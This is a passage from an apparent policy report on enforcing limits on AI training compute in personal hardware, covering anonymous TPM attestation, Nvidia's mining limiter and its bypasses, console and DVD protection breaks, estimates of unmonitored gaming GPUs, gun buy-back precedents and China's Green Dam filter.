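The verifier checks that g^s = E·y^c, which holds because g^(r + c·x) = g^r·(g^x)^c. The random r hides x, but the public value y would still identify the TPM.

The anonymous version keeps y hidden too. An issuer, usually the manufacturer, first gives the TPM a credential for x without learning x. With each report, the TPM and its host computer prove that they hold a valid credential for some secret number without revealing the number. The verifier learns that a genuine TPM signed the report, but not which one.

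A TPM can also add a pseudonym, B^x, to its reports. If B depends on the verifier's name, a verifier sees the same pseudonym each time and can link reports from the same machine, but two verifiers can't use their pseudonyms to match a machine. A state could use this to add up a machine's training over several months without knowing who owned it.

The method also lets an authority exclude a misbehaving device without identifying it. The authority adds a pseudonym from one of the device's past reports to a public list, and every other TPM must then prove that the pseudonym isn't its own. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, describes a separate proof for each entry on the list. At an assumed hundredth of a second per proof, a list of 1,000 violators would add ten seconds to every report. If a slightly inaccurate detector flagged a million innocent owners, their entries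 would add almost three hours.

Camenisch and colleagues set out to repair flaws that earlier researchers had found in the TPM 2.0 version of anonymous attestation. An attacker could use the TPM's commands to learn enough about its secret key to reduce the security of one common setting from 128 bits to about 85. Someone who later took over a computer could also recognise its past anonymous reports. An earlier repair by other researchers would have let a compromised TPM hide information in its signatures without the owner being able to detect it. The Trusted Computing Group adopted some of the fixes that Camenisch and colleagues proposed.

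Making attestation anonymous doesn't settle whether people should have to attest. Schoen considered anonymous attestation only the second-best solution for the public, and thought it best not to demand attestations from people at all. It also works much better for some purposes than for others. A film company deciding whether to send a film can refuse a bad report without knowing who sent it. A state enforcing a compute limit would want to find the machine that sent a bad report, and if a report didn't arrive, it couldn't tell whose was missing. Enforcement would therefore require breaking the anonymity at some point, or making the computer useless without a good report.

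*Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) reports that anonymous attestation and Intel's variant of it, Enhanced Privacy ID, were deployed on billions of devices, but for narrow purposes. Intel says it shut down its attestation service for Enhanced Privacy ID in April 2025. Its more recent products support only an ordinary signature scheme. Intel had already dropped the variant from newer server chips, a decision in which home users' privacy played no part. The main reason, according to Intel's support page, was that data-centre customers wanted more control and less dependence on Intel.

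### Where attestation became a condition of access

Microsoft did more than anyone to put TPMs in home computers, which created much of the hardware base for attestation. Since October 2021, Windows 11 has officially required TPM 2.0. Owners who refused could switch to another operating system or stay on Windows 10, for which Microsoft ended free standard support in October 2025. Microsoft announced in January 2026 that Windows 11 had passed a billion users. That figure doesn't measure the use of attestation, because the rule only requires the chip to be present, and Windows can keep working without sending anyone a signed report.

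On Android phones, individual app developers require attestation. Google's Play Integrity service, which replaced SafetyNet, lets a developer check whether an app is running on a phone with approved software. Stallman reports that some banking apps won't run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, for this reason. The Trusted Computing Group's example of a bank that insists on attestation has partly come true, though the banks concerned want it to prevent fraud and could presumably operate without it. A phone that fails the check can still make calls and run other programs. Google counted more than three billion active Android devices in 2021, but the check affects only people who use an app that requires it.

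Game companies make similar demands on PCs. Since 2021, Riot Games has required TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot, which blocks unsigned boot software, to play its shooting game Valorant on Windows 11. Activision added the same requirements for Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 in 2025 and checks them remotely through Microsoft's servers. People who refuse can't play those games on their PCs. The requirements apply only to PCs used to play these games, and players can stop playing.

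People who play demanding games matter disproportionately to a compute limit because they own the best home hardware for training AI models. Many of them have already accepted attestation to keep matches fair. But the game company checks their computers only when they want to play, so they can restart them afterwards under another operating system and train a model all night.

In 2023 Google engineers published Web Environment Integrity, a much further-reaching proposal that would have let websites ask a browser for a signed statement about the device and software it was running on. Twenty years earlier, Schoen's first example of abuse had been a website that demanded attestation. The engineers considered deliberately leaving a small share of requests unanswered so that websites couldn't turn away everyone who lacked a statement. Mozilla and other browser makers objected anyway, and Google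 dropped the proposal in November 2023 in favour of a narrower check on media embedded in Android apps.

| Scheme | Who demanded it | What refusal cost | Devices covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Microsoft | The current version of Windows | More than a billion users, though the rule requires a chip rather than reports |
| Play Integrity | Developers of individual apps | Those apps | Available across an Android base of more than three billion; used only where an app asks |
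| Anti-cheat systems | Game companies | Those games on a PC | The PCs of each game's players |
| Web Environment Integrity | Websites, had Google adopted it | Access to those websites | None in general use |

Attestation spread where a company controlled something people wanted and could withhold it. The web proposal might have worked the same way, but it affected a shared system that no single company was supposed to control, and it met much stronger opposition.

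Training a model on a home computer needs no online service once the owner has downloaded the software and data. A state could make internet access depend on attestation, which would put heavy pressure on most people. But an owner could use an approved computer for the internet and carry the data to a second one that never goes online, and would lose nothing if the second failed to report. To control the second computer, the state would need it to have a chip that automatically stops working without permission, such as one with an expiring licence.

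### The dispute over compulsory functions in AI chips

Governments and companies have begun to argue about such functions in data-centre chips. The Chip Security Act, which US Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a way of verifying the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad. Its supporters wanted to stop chips being smuggled to China. As introduced, the bill dealt with export-controlled chips and did not set up licences for what people compute.

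China reacted before any such law existed. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia publicly replied that its chips did not have backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and should not have them. It argued that a built-in shutdown function would help hackers and hostile governments. It also rejected the comparison with features that find or erase a lost phone, because those are optional software that the user controls.

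That last argument closely resembles Schoen's, because both are objections to a function that works against the hardware's owner. By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install the software, and Nvidia said that it couldn't use it to shut chips down. The company was willing to offer reporting as a service to data centres that wanted to track their equipment, which is very different from a compulsory control.

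The researcher Jai Vipra had anticipated much of this dispute in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*. The paper argues that if America imposed controls on everyone else's chips, other countries couldn't verify that it wasn't making unrestricted chips for itself or adding secret backdoors. In Vipra's view, this would give them a strong reason to develop their own chips, and the controls would fail at their original purpose while still letting governments and companies watch users. Vipra also expects function creep, where a control is used for more than its original purpose, as with facial recognition that police first adopt to find missing children and then use for other things.

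Her argument about trust is strongest against controls that one country imposes alone. The coalition in the MIRI draft would have to agree on the design and let each member inspect it, which might reduce the suspicion. But inspection has limits. Schoen warned in 2003 that security hardware could leak secrets through the signatures it produces, and Camenisch and colleagues treated a sabotaged TPM as a realistic threat. Nvidia's denial couldn't settle the matter for a government with its own chip engineers, and a home user would have even less means of checking what a compulsory control does.

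## How hardware usage restrictions have held up in practice

In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its RTX 3060 gaming card would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, a lawful use, at about half speed. This is the closest precedent for a home graphics card that slows AI training. Nvidia had to recognise an unwanted use of an ordinary device, then keep the restriction working even though owners could earn money by removing it.

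### The mining limiter

In 2021, Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, paid people to repeat a hashing calculation on graphics cards. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, reported that one RTX 3090 could earn about $15 a day, and that professional miners were buying cards by the pallet while gamers found empty shelves. In response, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver (the software that controls the card) for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum's algorithm and cut the mining rate by around 50 percent. Miners could instead buy a new line of cards that had no display outputs and were useless for games.

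The mining cards were a poor substitute for gaming cards. The best one computed 86 million hashes a second on 320 watts, compared with 98 million on 224 watts for an RTX 3080, and miners couldn't resell mining cards to gamers. Smith and Cutress still expected them to do more lasting good than the limiter, which they compared to copy protection. Miners would need to crack only one driver to unlock every RTX 3060. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, an Nvidia spokesman responded to such doubts by saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

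The limiter lasted less than three weeks after the card went on sale on 25 February, because Nvidia itself released a driver that let the card mine at full speed. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that this was a test version for developers, and that Nvidia said it had inadvertently included code for internal use. The cards accepted the driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature, not because anyone had defeated the handshake. Nvidia withdrew it, but too many people already had copies, and these had no expiry date. The damage was partial, because the driver ran on Windows while most large miners used Linux, and some of its other checks for mining still worked.

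Petrie's rollback protection would have only partly solved the problem, because a miner with a working driver has no reason to install an update that would block that driver. Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at about $5 a day. At that rate, a card bought at the $329 list price would have paid for itself in about 66 days.

Nvidia recovered by revising the limiter and, in May 2021, extending it to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, promised that cards people had already bought would keep their full speed. Nvidia could hardly have limited those cards anyway, since their owners could keep their old drivers. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* stated that over 80 percent of the current generation of gaming cards shipped that quarter had the limiter, less than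 six months after the first announcement. A government with the main manufacturer's cooperation could probably get a restriction into most new cards within a year.

NVIDIA struggled to keep its limit on graphics cards' mining speed in place. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported in August that outside mining software had raised the limited cards from 50 percent of their full speed to 68–70 percent. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that it had restored full speed on every limited model but two. Independent testers confirmed this on an RTX 3080 Ti, which went from 85–88 million hashes a second to 117 million, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). The two exceptions, both launched in 2022, had a third version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware's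 *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that NiceHash soon restored them to 90 percent of full speed.

In February 2022, between the partial and the full recovery, criminals broke into Nvidia's network. A group called Lapsus$ allegedly stole a terabyte of data and threatened to publish it unless Nvidia removed the limiter, according to Forkast. PortSwigger's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* describes a further demand that Nvidia publish the source code of its drivers. Nvidia said it expected no disruption to its business, and it kept the limiter. There is no public evidence that the stolen data helped NiceHash, but other criminals soon signed malware with two of Nvidia's stolen certificates, which had expired but were still accepted by Windows. The theft showed that a restriction built into millions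 of devices makes the manufacturer a target. A compute limit would attract more capable thieves, including foreign intelligence services.

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. Within a day, the head of mining at Bitfarms declared GPU mining dead, as Data Center Dynamics reported, although some miners moved to other currencies. About a month later, Nvidia dropped its mining limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the new driver on an RTX 3080 Ti by mining a currency similar to Ethereum, and the rate rose from 75 million hashes a second to over 103 million.

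It is hard to tell whether the limiter helped gamers. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) noted that card prices had fallen steadily since the start of 2022, but income from mining fell too. According to PC Gamer, miners could also switch to currencies the limiter didn't cover, or mine one of those alongside Ethereum to use the card's full power.

A similar limiter on AI training would achieve little even while it worked. If training gets three times more efficient each year, a card held to 70 percent of its speed would be only about four months behind an unrestricted one (ln(1/0.7) / ln 3 years).

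### Game consoles and films

Console makers have tried for much longer to stop owners from running unapproved software, with widely varying results. The restrictions on Sony's PlayStation 3, launched in November 2006, lasted about four years. At the end of 2010, outsiders used a mistake in how Sony produced its signatures to work out the company's private signing key. Sony couldn't change the matching public key in consoles it had already sold. It sued the people involved under the American law against circumventing copy protection and settled with the best-known of them in 2011, but the signing key stayed public.

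Nintendo's restrictions on what software the Switch could run lasted about 13 months. In April 2018, researchers published a flaw in the permanent code that starts the console, which Nintendo could fix only in new units. The law was more effective against people who sold ways around the restrictions. In 2022, an American court sentenced Gary Bowser, a member of a group that sold devices for running pirated Switch games, to 40 months in prison.

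For more than ten years after Microsoft launched the Xbox One in 2013, no one publicly released a widely usable way to break its protections. One reason was good engineering. Another was probably that Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a restricted developer mode for a small fee, so hobbyists had less reason to attack the main protection. Sony did the opposite with the PlayStation 3 in April 2010, when it removed an official option to install Linux, and outsiders extracted the console's signing key within a year.

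Film companies protected DVDs with both encryption and the law. DVD players went on sale in Japan in late 1996, and a program that decrypted the discs appeared online in October 1999. The encryption used short keys, and one software player had failed to hide its key properly. American law already banned distributing such programs, with up to five years in prison for a first offence committed for profit. A court ordered the magazine *2600* to stop posting the program or linking to it, but Norwegian courts acquitted one of its authors. The law kept decryption out of mainstream American products, but copies of the program remained easy to find. Film companies could tolerate this because they made money as long as most customers kept paying.

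### Licence terms and export versions

At the end of 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its gaming drivers to forbid their use in data centres, except for cryptocurrency work. Nvidia relied on contract law and built no technical barrier. The licence probably deters large Western cloud companies, which Nvidia could sue or refuse to supply. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that some customers bought large numbers of gaming cards and connected them for AI training in breach of the terms, either to save money or to avoid export controls.

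Performance limits on chips made for export have held up better technically. After the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips. No way of restoring the links' full speed became widely known. But the limit no longer prevented what the American government cared about, since DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s with software designed to make do with the slower links. The government banned exports of the H800 about a year after the original rules.

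At the end of 2023, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D in China, a gaming card with about a tenth fewer working cores than the standard 4090. Its 2025 successor, the RTX 5090 D, has as many cores as the ordinary 5090, but its rated AI performance is 29 percent lower. So Nvidia can sell a gaming card that is deliberately worse at AI but runs games almost as well. However, about four months of algorithmic progress would make up for a 29 percent loss, roughly the same as for the weakened mining limiter.

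| Restriction | How long it held | What broke or weakened it | What stood behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mining limiter | Under three weeks | Nvidia's own signed driver | Engineering |
| Revised mining limiter | Under three months in full, about a year in part | Outside mining software | Engineering |
| PlayStation 3 | About four years | An error in Sony's signatures | Engineering and anti-circumvention law |
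| Nintendo Switch, first version | About 13 months | A flaw in permanent code | Engineering and anti-circumvention law |
| Xbox One | More than ten years | No widely usable break in that time | Engineering and anti-circumvention law |
| DVD encryption | About three years | Short keys and a badly protected player | Engineering and anti-circumvention law |
| Ban on gaming cards in data centres | Never physically prevented the use | Buyers ignored the licence | Contract |
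| H800 | About a year, until the export ban | Software that coped with slower links | Engineering and export law |

### Physical access

Researchers with physical access to commercial hardware have forged its attestation reports. Intel and AMD say the affected products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. That position is reasonable for cloud companies, which can restrict access to their hardware and have no wish to deceive their customers' checks, but the owner of a home computer has unlimited physical access to it.

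*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes three kinds of attackers: those who spend little and are very afraid of discovery, those who spend a lot but want to stay hidden, and those who spend a lot and don't care who finds out. A forged report is most useful to attackers who want to stay hidden, because the state continues to believe the machine complies.

### What a compute limit would change

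Nvidia had an easier time detecting Ethereum mining than a state would have detecting AI training. Every miner had to perform the same published calculation and couldn't alter it to confuse Nvidia's limiter without losing the reward. Someone training a model can rearrange the work freely, as long as the model still learns.

On the other hand, miners risked no punishment, and NiceHash could publicly announce its success and use it to attract customers. A criminal ban on bypassing a compute limit would force such businesses to operate in secret, and most people would probably not risk prison for a hobby. The console and DVD cases suggest that such a law can be used to punish sellers and keep a tool out of ordinary shops, but can't remove the copies people already have.

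A state would also have longer to catch an offender. Copying a film takes minutes, but a training run on one card might take a year. If the authorities had a 10 percent chance of discovering the run in any given month, they would have a 72 percent chance of catching it within the year (1 − 0.9^12). Better algorithms would reduce this advantage. If training became three times more efficient each year, then after about 2.3 years the same run would take only a month, and the chance of discovery would drop to 10 percent.

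The largest difference is how many failures each scheme can tolerate. Nvidia would have achieved its aim if the limiter had deterred nine miners in ten. Suppose 1,000 people are determined to break a compute limit, and hardware and law together stop all but ten of them. As long as a forbidden run needs about 400 gaming cards working for a year, ten people with one card each are not much of a threat. If a single card were enough, any of the ten could train the forbidden model, and the scheme would have to stop each of the 1,000 people with 99.99 percent reliability to have a 90 percent chance that nobody succeeds.

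Even that figure assumes that people succeed or fail independently at getting around the restrictions, and on these devices they haven't. Nvidia's driver removed the restriction from the whole first batch of cards at once, and Sony's lost key affected every PlayStation 3 it had sold. After one engineer's mistake, a scheme that had stopped nearly everyone could stop only the people who fear the law. This risk is hard to eliminate because manufacturers need unrestricted software to develop and test their products.

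A state could reduce the number of people trying to break the restriction by offering a legal alternative, as Microsoft did with its developer mode. Cheap access to supervised computers in data centres would satisfy many hobbyists and students. People who want to train a forbidden model would still try to break the restriction, but fewer skilled people would help them.

A vendor's willingness to cooperate would also matter. Nvidia chose to add the mining limiter, decided which cards would have it and removed it when it was no longer useful. The company opposes mandatory kill switches. Its security chief compared them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control, according to Tom's Hardware. A government could force Nvidia to include a restriction, but it would depend on the company's engineers to find and fix flaws for as long as the cards remained in use. Those fixes would not reach older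 cards that never had the restriction.

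## Counts of devices that attestation cannot reach

A rule that requires controls in new chips doesn't cover the computers people already own. Most of those computers are too slow to matter for a compute limit, but a few million contain powerful graphics cards.

### Machines already sold

In November 2025 Jeffrey Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, told investors that about 1.5 billion PCs were in use and 500 million of them could not run Windows 11, according to heise online's *Windows 10* (2025). Because Windows 11 officially requires a TPM, this is the nearest thing to a count of PCs that could not send attestation reports. The figure is rough, since Clarke was speaking from memory and Dell profits when people replace old PCs. Windows 11 also rejects older processors. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 26H2 system requirements and hardware compatibility explained* lists Intel's eighth generation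 and AMD's Ryzen 2000 series as the oldest in their ranges that qualify. Some PCs with earlier processors have a working TPM 2.0, so fewer than 500 million lack one.

The share is probably lower in companies, which replace PCs more often than households do. According to Windows Report's *Millions of Business PCs to Miss Windows 11 Upgrade Deadline, Analysts Warn*, the research firm Omdia counted about 550 million corporate PCs still on Windows 10. One of its analysts said that about 20 percent of "those systems" failed Windows 11's hardware requirements. If he meant all 550 million, about 110 million machines failed.

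An old PC by itself is too slow to break a compute limit. A typical four-core processor from 2016 performs about 4 × 10^11 operations a second, and at 40 percent of that speed it would take 2,000 years to complete 10^22 FLOP. Few PCs have anything faster. Peddie (2026) forecasts in *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter* that only 12 percent will have a separate graphics chip by 2029. But an owner can put a powerful card into an old PC that has no TPM, so the number of cards matters more than the number of PCs.

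Manufacturers shipped 12.0 million graphics cards in the third quarter of 2025 (Peddie, 2025) and 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, 2026), or about 48 million a year. The earlier report forecast 152 million cards in use by 2029, and the later one forecasts 193 million by 2030. Dividing these totals by yearly shipments suggests that a card stays in use for three to four years. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) warns that the figures count cards shipped rather than sold, and questions their quality.

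Many cards last much longer than four years. Steam (2026), an online shop for PC games, surveys its users' hardware every month. In January 2026, 1.68 percent of surveyed users had a GTX 1060, which Nvidia launched in 2016, and 0.22 percent had a GTX 970 from 2014. Insider Gaming's *Steam's Most Popular GPU Is Over Four Years Old* (2025) noted that the most common card in October 2025 had come out in February 2021. People also keep spare cards in cupboards. TechPowerUp (2023) carried a press release that put total sales since 2000 at over 2.1 billion cards, though most of those are now scrap or far too slow to train anything useful.

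Suppose a government required controls in every new card from a certain date, and older cards lasted four more years on average, with the same fraction of those remaining going out of use each year. About 29 percent of the older cards would still be in use after five years and 8 percent after ten. By then they would supply only a tiny part of the world's computing power, but Scher and colleagues point out that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

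### Top-end gaming cards

In the same survey, 0.41 percent of users had an RTX 3090, 0.76 percent an RTX 4090 and 0.37 percent an RTX 5090, which are top-end cards from three successive Nvidia generations. TechSpot reports an analyst's estimate that Steam has over 200 million monthly users, which would mean about three million of them have one of these cards.

The RTX 3090, launched in 2020, is the slowest of them. Wccftech gives its speed as 71 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Previews Ampere Kicker To Turing GPU Accelerator* gives 142 trillion, but for a mode that also adds up the results at 16-bit precision. Training normally adds them up at 32 bits to avoid rounding errors, so the lower figure applies. At 40 percent of that speed, the card completes about 9 × 10^20 FLOP in a year.

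| Device | Estimated number | FLOP a year, each | Needed for 10^22 FLOP in a year | Needed for 10^24 FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC that cannot run Windows 11, processor only | 500 million | 5 × 10^18 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| RTX 3090 | 820,000 | 9 × 10^20 | 11 | 1,100 |
| RTX 4090 | 1.5 million | 2.1 × 10^21 | 5 | 480 |
| RTX 5090 | 740,000 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 4 | 400 |

Together, the three types of card could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, the same as 460,000 H100s and roughly twelve times the compute of the largest training runs of 2025. Nobody could use more than a small part of this, because the cards belong to about three million people.

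The card counts could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The user total is an outsider's estimate, and the survey misses people who use their cards only for work. The survey's results are also noisy. The share of users with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory rose by 5.85 percentage points in one month, far more than new purchases could explain.

### Electricity for a training run at home

Eleven RTX 3090s could complete 10^22 FLOP in a year, the level above which the MIRI draft requires official approval and monitoring. The cards themselves could go unmonitored, because the draft lets people keep 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring and it takes 14 RTX 3090s to equal one H100. Scher and colleagues list eleven methods for finding chips, from sales records to whistleblowers, and mark none as useful for finding a single H100. Their timetable for registering clusters lists "Never" as the date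 for one H100.

Each RTX 3090 draws 350 watts, so eleven draw 3.9 kilowatts. A house can supply that, since an electric car charger often draws seven kilowatts. Unlike a charger, the cards run day and night, so they use about 34,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times as much as an average American home.

A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 1,100 cards and 390 kilowatts. A large American house has a connection of about 48 kilowatts, so doing this at home would require new cables from the electricity company. The power use would look much less odd in a warehouse, because many ordinary businesses use that much. Scher and colleagues give power monitoring no value for finding clusters of 1,000 H100s or fewer, which draw up to about 700 kilowatts. If 1,100 people each ran one card, no single electricity bill would stand out, but they would have to link their machines over the internet.

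### Machines kept offline

Training needs no internet connection once the data is on disk. Under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^22 FLOP would train a model with about 9 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. At two bytes per token, the data takes up 370 gigabytes, about as much as a few large games, and downloads in eight hours at 100 megabits a second. More than half of the users in Steam's survey had over a terabyte of disk space in total. Eleven RTX 3090s together have enough memory for the training and can exchange results over cables inside the house, and the finished model would fit on a USB stick.

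A computer that never goes online sends no attestation reports, and the verifier can't tell whether it is training a model, switched off or in a landfill. If PCs last six years on average, about 250 million of the world's 1.5 billion stop reporting every year for innocent reasons. A state that made missing reports an offence would have to require people to declare every computer they scrapped, sold or put away, and then check those declarations.

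An expiring licence would avoid this. With a one-month licence, an RTX 3090 could complete only about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP between renewals, but its owner could save the model, renew the licence and continue training. Expiry would therefore limit training only if each renewal included a trustworthy record of what the card had done, or if the regulator had some other reason to refuse renewal.

Licences also depend on hardware features that existing gaming cards were not designed to have. Scher and colleagues mention locks that need approval from several countries, but only as an option for new AI chips. For existing chips, they suggest adding tracking to firmware updates that also contain important security patches, so that owners have a reason to install them. They admit that people could choose not to update. This would be easiest for owners of offline machines, which have little need for security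 patches.

### Home-made hardware

People could also avoid controls by building their own chips, though these would be much slower than the ones in shops. The most practical option is a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the buyer can rearrange with software. Intel advertised its Stratix 10, which costs thousands of dollars, at up to 10 trillion single-precision operations a second, compared with 36 trillion for the RTX 3090. Only a few companies sell large programmable chips, so a state could regulate them the same way as AI chips.

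Open chip designs are harder to control because anyone can remove a licence check from them, though they still need a factory to make the chip. RISC-V is a free standard for processor instructions, and researchers have published complete designs based on it, including circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI uses. From 2020, Google paid for the American manufacturer SkyWater to make amateurs' designs using technology from around 2001. A chip of ten square millimetres made this way might hold a few hundred multipliers running at 100 megahertz, which would make it about a thousand times slower than an RTX 3090.

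Making the chip at home is slower still. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with about 100 transistors in his parents' garage, while the chip in an RTX 3090 graphics card has 28 billion. Regulators of personal computers could ignore home-made chips for a long time, and should worry much more about a commercial chip factory in a country that refused to join the regime.

### Registration and buy-back

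To reach the existing cards, a state would first have to find out who owns them. Shops and manufacturers have some sales records, but these don't show who owns a card after its first owner sells it. So the state would have to ask owners to report their cards, as some governments have done with guns.

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic firearms after the 2019 Christchurch attacks and paid owners to give them up. The Auditor-General reported in 2020 that people had handed in or modified about 61,000 newly banned guns. Estimates of the original total ranged from 55,000 to 240,000, so owners could have handed in or modified anywhere from a quarter to nearly all of them. New Zealand had kept no register of most of these guns, just as no country keeps one of graphics cards, so nobody could narrow the range.

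Registration without payment has gone worse. A 2013 New York law required owners of certain semi-automatic rifles to register them. By mid-2015 about 24,000 people had registered some 45,000 weapons, while the gun industry estimated that the state had around a million. Even if the true number was half that, owners had registered fewer than one in ten. Canada's register of rifles and shotguns did much better, eventually listing about seven million guns. But the federal Auditor General reported in 2002 that it would cost over a billion Canadian dollars, compared with a promised net cost of two million, and Parliament abolished it ten years later.

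Australia's compulsory buy-back of 1996 and 1997 took in about 650,000 guns, perhaps a fifth of the country's total. It had broad public support after a massacre, and it paid owners for their guns. This is probably the best model for graphics cards. At their launch prices, the three million cards in the table would cost about $5 billion, which a coalition of large states could easily afford. If someone could make a card that ran games equally well but trained AI badly, most gamers might be happy to accept it as a replacement.

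Scher and colleagues propose similar payments for owners of larger clusters. Owners could sell their chips to the state or keep them in a monitored building with subsidised electricity. The state would also buy broken chips and confirm their destruction, so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret. A home user could train permitted models on a graphics card in a distant building, but games would not run very well on it.

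If nine owners in ten complied, about 300,000 of the three million cards would remain. Anyone planning a forbidden training run would have the strongest reason to keep a card, so the remaining cards would not be a random sample. The gun schemes show how many ordinary owners comply, but they are little guide to how people planning such a run would behave, since most ordinary owners of graphics cards were never going to train a dangerous model.

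### Resale controls, electricity records and searches

Resale controls would make it harder to accumulate the remaining cards. Every second-hand sale could go through a registered dealer, who would record the buyer and refuse anyone who already had several cards. Police could pose as sellers. Scher and colleagues rate sting operations and monitoring of the black market as very useful against clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, but of no use against a single H100. These measures interfere little with private life, but they can't stop someone from using a card they already own.

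Electricity records can reveal a house with eleven graphics cards. From 2006, British Columbia let local authorities obtain the addresses of homes that used more than 93 kilowatt-hours a day, about three times the average, to find indoor cannabis farms. Eleven RTX 3090s use 92 kilowatt-hours a day, so the rest of the household's use would push the home over that threshold. Some homes on such lists use that much electricity for innocent reasons, and a heat pump and an electric car can now put a home over the threshold in winter. Authorities could reduce false alarms by using data from modern meters to look for a load that never varies between day and night or summer and winter.

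Faster cards make this method less useful. Four RTX 5090s would do the same work in a year using 55 kilowatt-hours a day, well below British Columbia's threshold. A single RTX 3090 uses about eight kilowatt-hours a day, which no utility could distinguish from ordinary variation between homes.

That leaves home searches, if courts allowed them. Suppose 300,000 hidden cards were spread among a billion households with computers. Inspectors searching at random would enter about 3,300 homes for each card they found. At three homes every working day, one inspector would take about five years to find one. Informers and old sales records would improve the odds, but most of the homes searched would still contain no hidden card.

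### How much the hidden cards matter

Whether any of this is worth doing depends on how many cards a forbidden training run needs. The table starts from a run of 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for the same capability falls by two-thirds each year. It also assumes that owners have hidden 82,000 RTX 3090s, a tenth of the world's total.

| Years from now | RTX 3090s needed for a one-year run | Power they draw | Separate runs that 82,000 hidden cards could support |
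|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 390 kW | 74 |
| 2 | 120 | 43 kW | 670 |
| 4 | 14 | 5 kW | 5,900 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.7 kW | 41,000 |

Today, anyone who wanted to use the hidden cards would have to buy more than a thousand of them from people who owned them illegally. Police could disrupt those purchases without entering any homes. After four years, the cards needed would fit in a spare room, and police might still find them through electricity records. After six years, two cards in one PC would be enough, though their limited memory would probably delay this somewhat. Police would then probably find them only through searches or informers.

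Slower progress would delay the point at which a single card could do the training, and more of today's cards would wear out before then. With a threefold improvement each year, a single RTX 3090 could do the training after 6.4 years. If cards last four years on average, about a fifth of today's would still be in use. If a research ban held the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, this would take 17 years, and only about 1 percent would be left. A state that slowed research that much and put effective controls into new cards could let most of the old ones wear out, and would have far less reason to search for them.

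## Cases of governments putting controls in personal devices

Even if a state let old graphics cards wear out, it would have to put controls into new ones, and those controls could outlast the government that ordered them. Governments and companies have already put filters, scanners and identifying marks into personal devices for other reasons. These cases give some idea of how often the function creep that Vipra expects happens.

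### China's filter for home computers

In May 2009 China's industry ministry ordered manufacturers to supply a filter called Green Dam with every PC sold in the country from 1 July. The official aim was to keep harmful information from "influencing and poisoning young people", according to a US congressional commission (CECC, *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1*, 2009). Owners could turn the filter off or remove it, though many people never change what comes with a computer.

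The filter went well beyond protecting children. In tests for the OpenNet Initiative's report *China's Green Dam*, the filter closed the browser when someone opened certain sites linked to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. It also closed Notepad, a simple text editor, when someone typed in the address of one such site. Wolchok, Yao and Halderman (2009), in *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, unscrambled the program's word lists and found political phrases as well as obscenities. The Chinese journalist Li Datong put the totals at about 6,000 political terms and 2,000 related to pornography.

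Green Dam's developers could use updates to change what it blocked without telling the owner. After one update in June 2009, the OpenNet testers found that the filter no longer blocked the pornography they tried but still blocked political and religious material. They thought the change was probably a mistake. Wolchok and colleagues discovered that the developers had just disabled lists copied from an American product, which is a likely explanation. The same update blocked a website that explained how to reset Green Dam's password.

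Green Dam also kept a log of every site visited, even after the owner cleared the browser's history. OpenNet Initiative found no evidence that the log left the computer, although Wolchok and colleagues wrote that the software had an option to report to the authorities. In under 12 hours of testing, Wolchok's team also found that any website could take control of a PC running Green Dam. After the developers issued a fix, the team found another way to take control in about an hour.

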